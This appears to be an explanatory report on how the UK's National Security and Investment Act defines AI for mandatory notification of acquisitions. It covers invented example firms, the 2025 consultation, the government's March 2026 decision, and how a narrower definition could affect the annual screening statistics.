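A buyer has to notify because of AI only if the target's work passes two tests. The first is whether the target works on AI at all. The regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), define AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to do all of the following, with a specific objective in view:

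- perceive environments through the use of data;
- interpret data using automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, learning or communication;
- make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

The target must either research AI or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use it.

The second test is whether the work is for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.

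The purpose test is broader than its wording suggests. The official guidance, the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act*, lists speech recognition, image classification, machine inspection and automated parking systems as examples of identification, although it excludes automated parking from Advanced Robotics. The law firm Kingsley Napley argues that the definition could cover many digital marketing agencies.

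### Three invented firms

Suppose that a buyer wants to acquire the whole of each of these British companies.

The first company develops software that shops use to follow customers from one camera to the next. Because the software uses AI to track people, the buyer must notify the government of the deal. This adds one to the count of mandatory notifications under Artificial Intelligence, and may also add one under Suppliers to the Emergency Services if the company works for the police too.

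The second builds a general chatbot that answers questions and drafts text. This is AI under the first test, but answering questions isn't one of the listed purposes, so the buyer probably doesn't have to notify. That could change if the company adds speech recognition, or promotes the chatbot for finding security flaws in code, since the guidance lists "vulnerability discovery" under cyber security. Bristows' *National Security Regime* reports that companies struggle with this assessment because they have to consider what their AI could do as well as what it does now.

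How the chatbot deal appears in the statistics could therefore depend on whether and how the buyer notifies. If the buyer doesn't notify, the deal won't appear unless the government calls it in. If the buyer notifies voluntarily, the deal can appear under AI as a voluntary notification. A cautious buyer might send a mandatory notification, which the ISU must reject if the deal isn't notifiable. If the buyer then files again on the voluntary form, the deal can count twice.

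The third company is a recruitment agency that pays for another firm's AI tool to summarise CVs. It doesn't research AI or develop anything that uses it, so the buyer doesn't have to notify on AI grounds, and the deal shouldn't appear under AI. This could change if the agency built the tool into its own identity-checking software. The AI section of the guidance has no example of a company that only uses AI. The closest example is in the robotics section, where an audit company that uses a drone service is out of scope.

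Real cases are harder to classify. The BVCA (2025), the trade body for British private equity and venture capital, reports that some members had to notify the government of deals involving AI diagnostic tools for bone marrow imaging, heart imaging and sepsis detection. The government rejected notifications for AI that monitors and manages dementia and Parkinson's disease as out of scope. The BVCA calls this inconsistent. There may be a distinction, since a tool that reads scans identifies objects more obviously than one that manages a disease, but a buyer would have trouble predicting it.

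The AI count is therefore a poor measure of deals involving the most advanced AI. It can include a deal involving a maker of parking sensors and leave out one involving the developer of a capable chatbot.

### AI deals outside the mandatory test

A deal can carry the AI label in a voluntary notification even though the mandatory rules don't apply. The target may use AI for a purpose the rules don't list, such as forecasting the weather. The mandatory rules also don't cover purchases of assets, such as software or patents, or stakes that give the buyer only "material influence" over a company.

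These deals affect the call-in figures. The UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024), a review of the regulations, counts four AI call-ins that began with voluntary notifications between January 2022 and March 2024. The annual reports give 15 AI call-ins for that period, so voluntary notifications led to about 27% of them, close to the 30% for all areas (37 of 123). The review's table shows 3.3% for AI under a heading that suggests a share of AI call-ins, but that figure is four divided by all 123 call-ins.

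Other deals are important to AI but are counted under different areas. A company that designs or makes specialist AI processors can fall under Computing Hardware. If its chips are application-specific integrated circuits, which are built for one kind of task, the guidance puts them under Advanced Materials instead. The sale of a data centre that rents computers to AI developers but does no AI work itself would count under Data Infrastructure, if the buyer has to notify it. Someone studying investment in the whole AI supply chain would need the counts for all four areas, including AI, and these counts overlap.

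### The 2025 consultation

The government acknowledged complaints that the AI definition caught harmless activities in a 2023 call for evidence. It consulted on new definitions from 22 July to 14 October 2025. AI drew 25 responses, more than any other area, according to the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026).

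The proposal was to remove from scope companies that use "off the shelf" AI in their internal processes. It would also have moved the test from the purpose of an AI system to its abilities. PLC Magazine (2025) attributes the shift to the growing number of businesses that use AI internally. The new test would cover the development of AI systems that aren't available to consumers, that create or improve AI capabilities, or that make computation faster. Companies that test the safety of AI systems, assess the risk of disinformation or research dangerous capabilities would also be in scope, according to the law firm BCLP.

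Respondents generally welcomed the changes, but some thought the definition was still too broad. TheCityUK (2025), which represents financial and professional services, objected that the draft didn't clearly separate businesses that develop AI from those that use it. Other respondents wanted to exclude minor technical changes to AI systems and to limit the testing provisions to sensitive work such as security tests of the most advanced models.

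Some also asked for a threshold based on computing power. The BVCA pointed to US rules on outbound investment, which it describes as covering AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Those rules also cover AI for certain uses, including mass surveillance and cyber security. A threshold alone would probably miss the shop-camera company, whose software needs far less computing power to train.

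The government published its decision on 12 March 2026. It will limit the main part of the definition to companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, which should exclude most companies that only use them. It also promised to exclude:

- the use of non-consumer AI systems for routine business activities;
- the use of AI systems licensed from third parties;
- certain modifications and tests that companies carry out as part of routine deployment.

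It will reconsider which kinds of testing bear directly on national security. Its list of changes doesn't include a computing threshold.

Under the new definition, the recruitment agency would be more clearly out of scope, and the shop-camera company would probably stay in because it creates AI systems. The chatbot company could move into scope because it develops AI capabilities, whatever their purpose. Depending on the final wording, the new definition may therefore be narrower overall but still cover some AI developers that the present one misses.

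### Would risky deals go unnotified?

The case for narrowing the definition is that most notifications do not lead to a call-in. Even in AI's peak year, there were only about seven call-ins per 100 notifications. Each filing takes time and money, and the BVCA says delays can be serious for a start-up running out of cash. TheCityUK adds that some businesses notify only as a precaution, because the penalties for mistakes are severe.

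TheCityUK also compares the 1,079 notifications the UK reviewed in 2024-25 with 325 filings in the United States in 2024, and around 300 each in France and Germany. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the UK screens domestic buyers as well as foreign ones, which few other countries do. In 2024-25, 65% of the notifications it accepted had a UK-linked buyer.

The argument against narrowing the definition is that the government might not hear about a dangerous deal. The government used this argument when it refused to simplify the definition of Synthetic Biology any further. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a company can often adapt a commercial AI product for military use.

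Ministers can call in a deal that nobody notified, but only if they find out about it. None of the 14 non-notified deals that the government called in up to March 2024 involved AI. This could mean that the mandatory rules covered the risky AI deals, or that the ISU wasn't finding risky deals outside those rules. According to the review, its data can't include deals the government didn't know about. Even when ministers do step in, the buyer may already have copied the target's software, and an order to unwind the deal can't reliably undo that.

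The reply is strongest for the deals that the government says it wants to remove. A company that only uses a licensed AI tool has little AI technology for a hostile buyer to take. If the company is sensitive for another reason, such as its defence contracts, the buyer must still notify the government under the relevant area.

### Has the definition changed yet?

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have amended the regulations, so there is no date from which the changes would apply. In March 2026 it said it would put the new regulations before Parliament "later this year". On 28 September, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, still described the changes as "subject to secondary legislation". Any amendment should appear in Schedule 3 of the 2021 regulations, in the "latest available" version on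 the government's legislation website.

The 2026-27 report is the first that a new definition could affect. If the new rules took effect in February 2027, for example, that report would cover ten months under the old definition and two under the new one.

### Comparing years after the change

BCLP's summary of the original proposal puts the reduction at one to ten mandatory notifications a year. There were about 172 AI notifications in 2024-25, so even ten fewer would be a fall of about 6%. Chance alone would move a count of that size by more than 13 in about one year in three, so if the estimate is right, the effect will be too small to see in the annual figures.

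The effect could be larger, because the government has since promised more exclusions. An updated impact assessment is due with the new regulations and may contain a better estimate. The consultation's forecast for all areas together ranged from 10 fewer notifications a year to 35 more. Norton Rose Fulbright don't expect a material reduction.

A narrower definition would also change the call-in ratio. Suppose there are 200 AI notifications and 10 call-ins in a year, or five per 100. If the narrower definition excluded 40 harmless deals, the same 10 call-ins would be just over six per 100. AI would look riskier even though the government had treated every deal as before.

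The next table shows which figures could help to tell a change of definition from a real fall in AI deals.

| | If only the definition narrows | If there are fewer AI deals |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory AI notifications** | Fall | Fall |
| **Voluntary AI notifications** | Steady or rising | Probably fall |
| **AI call-ins** | Steady, if the excluded deals were low-risk | Probably fall |
| **Non-notified AI call-ins** | May rise | No reason to rise |
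| **Advanced Robotics notifications** | Steady | May fall too |

Voluntary notifications are the most useful of these, because some buyers who no longer have to notify will still want certainty. But there were only about 14 for AI in 2022-23. AI call-ins have varied between 4 and 12 a year under a single definition, so only a large change would suggest that a new definition had an effect. The annual reports don't break down non-notified call-ins by area. The 2024 review did, and a freedom of information request might produce newer figures.

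Advanced Robotics is a better comparison for AI than Data Infrastructure or Computing Hardware because the government isn't changing the definition of Advanced Robotics. Data Infrastructure will expand to cover all data centres run by third parties, and Computing Hardware will become part of a new Semiconductors area. AI notifications could fall and Data Infrastructure notifications rise in the same year without any change in what buyers are acquiring. Water will also become a notifiable area, and the extra notifications will slightly reduce AI's share of the total, so it is safer to compare numbers of deals than shares.

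Data from outside the screening system would help most. PLC Magazine compared notifications with official merger statistics for 2024-25 and found that notifications rose by 26% while the number of inward and domestic deals fell by 3.3%. A similar count of AI company takeovers, using the same definition of AI every year, would show whether the deals themselves had become rarer.
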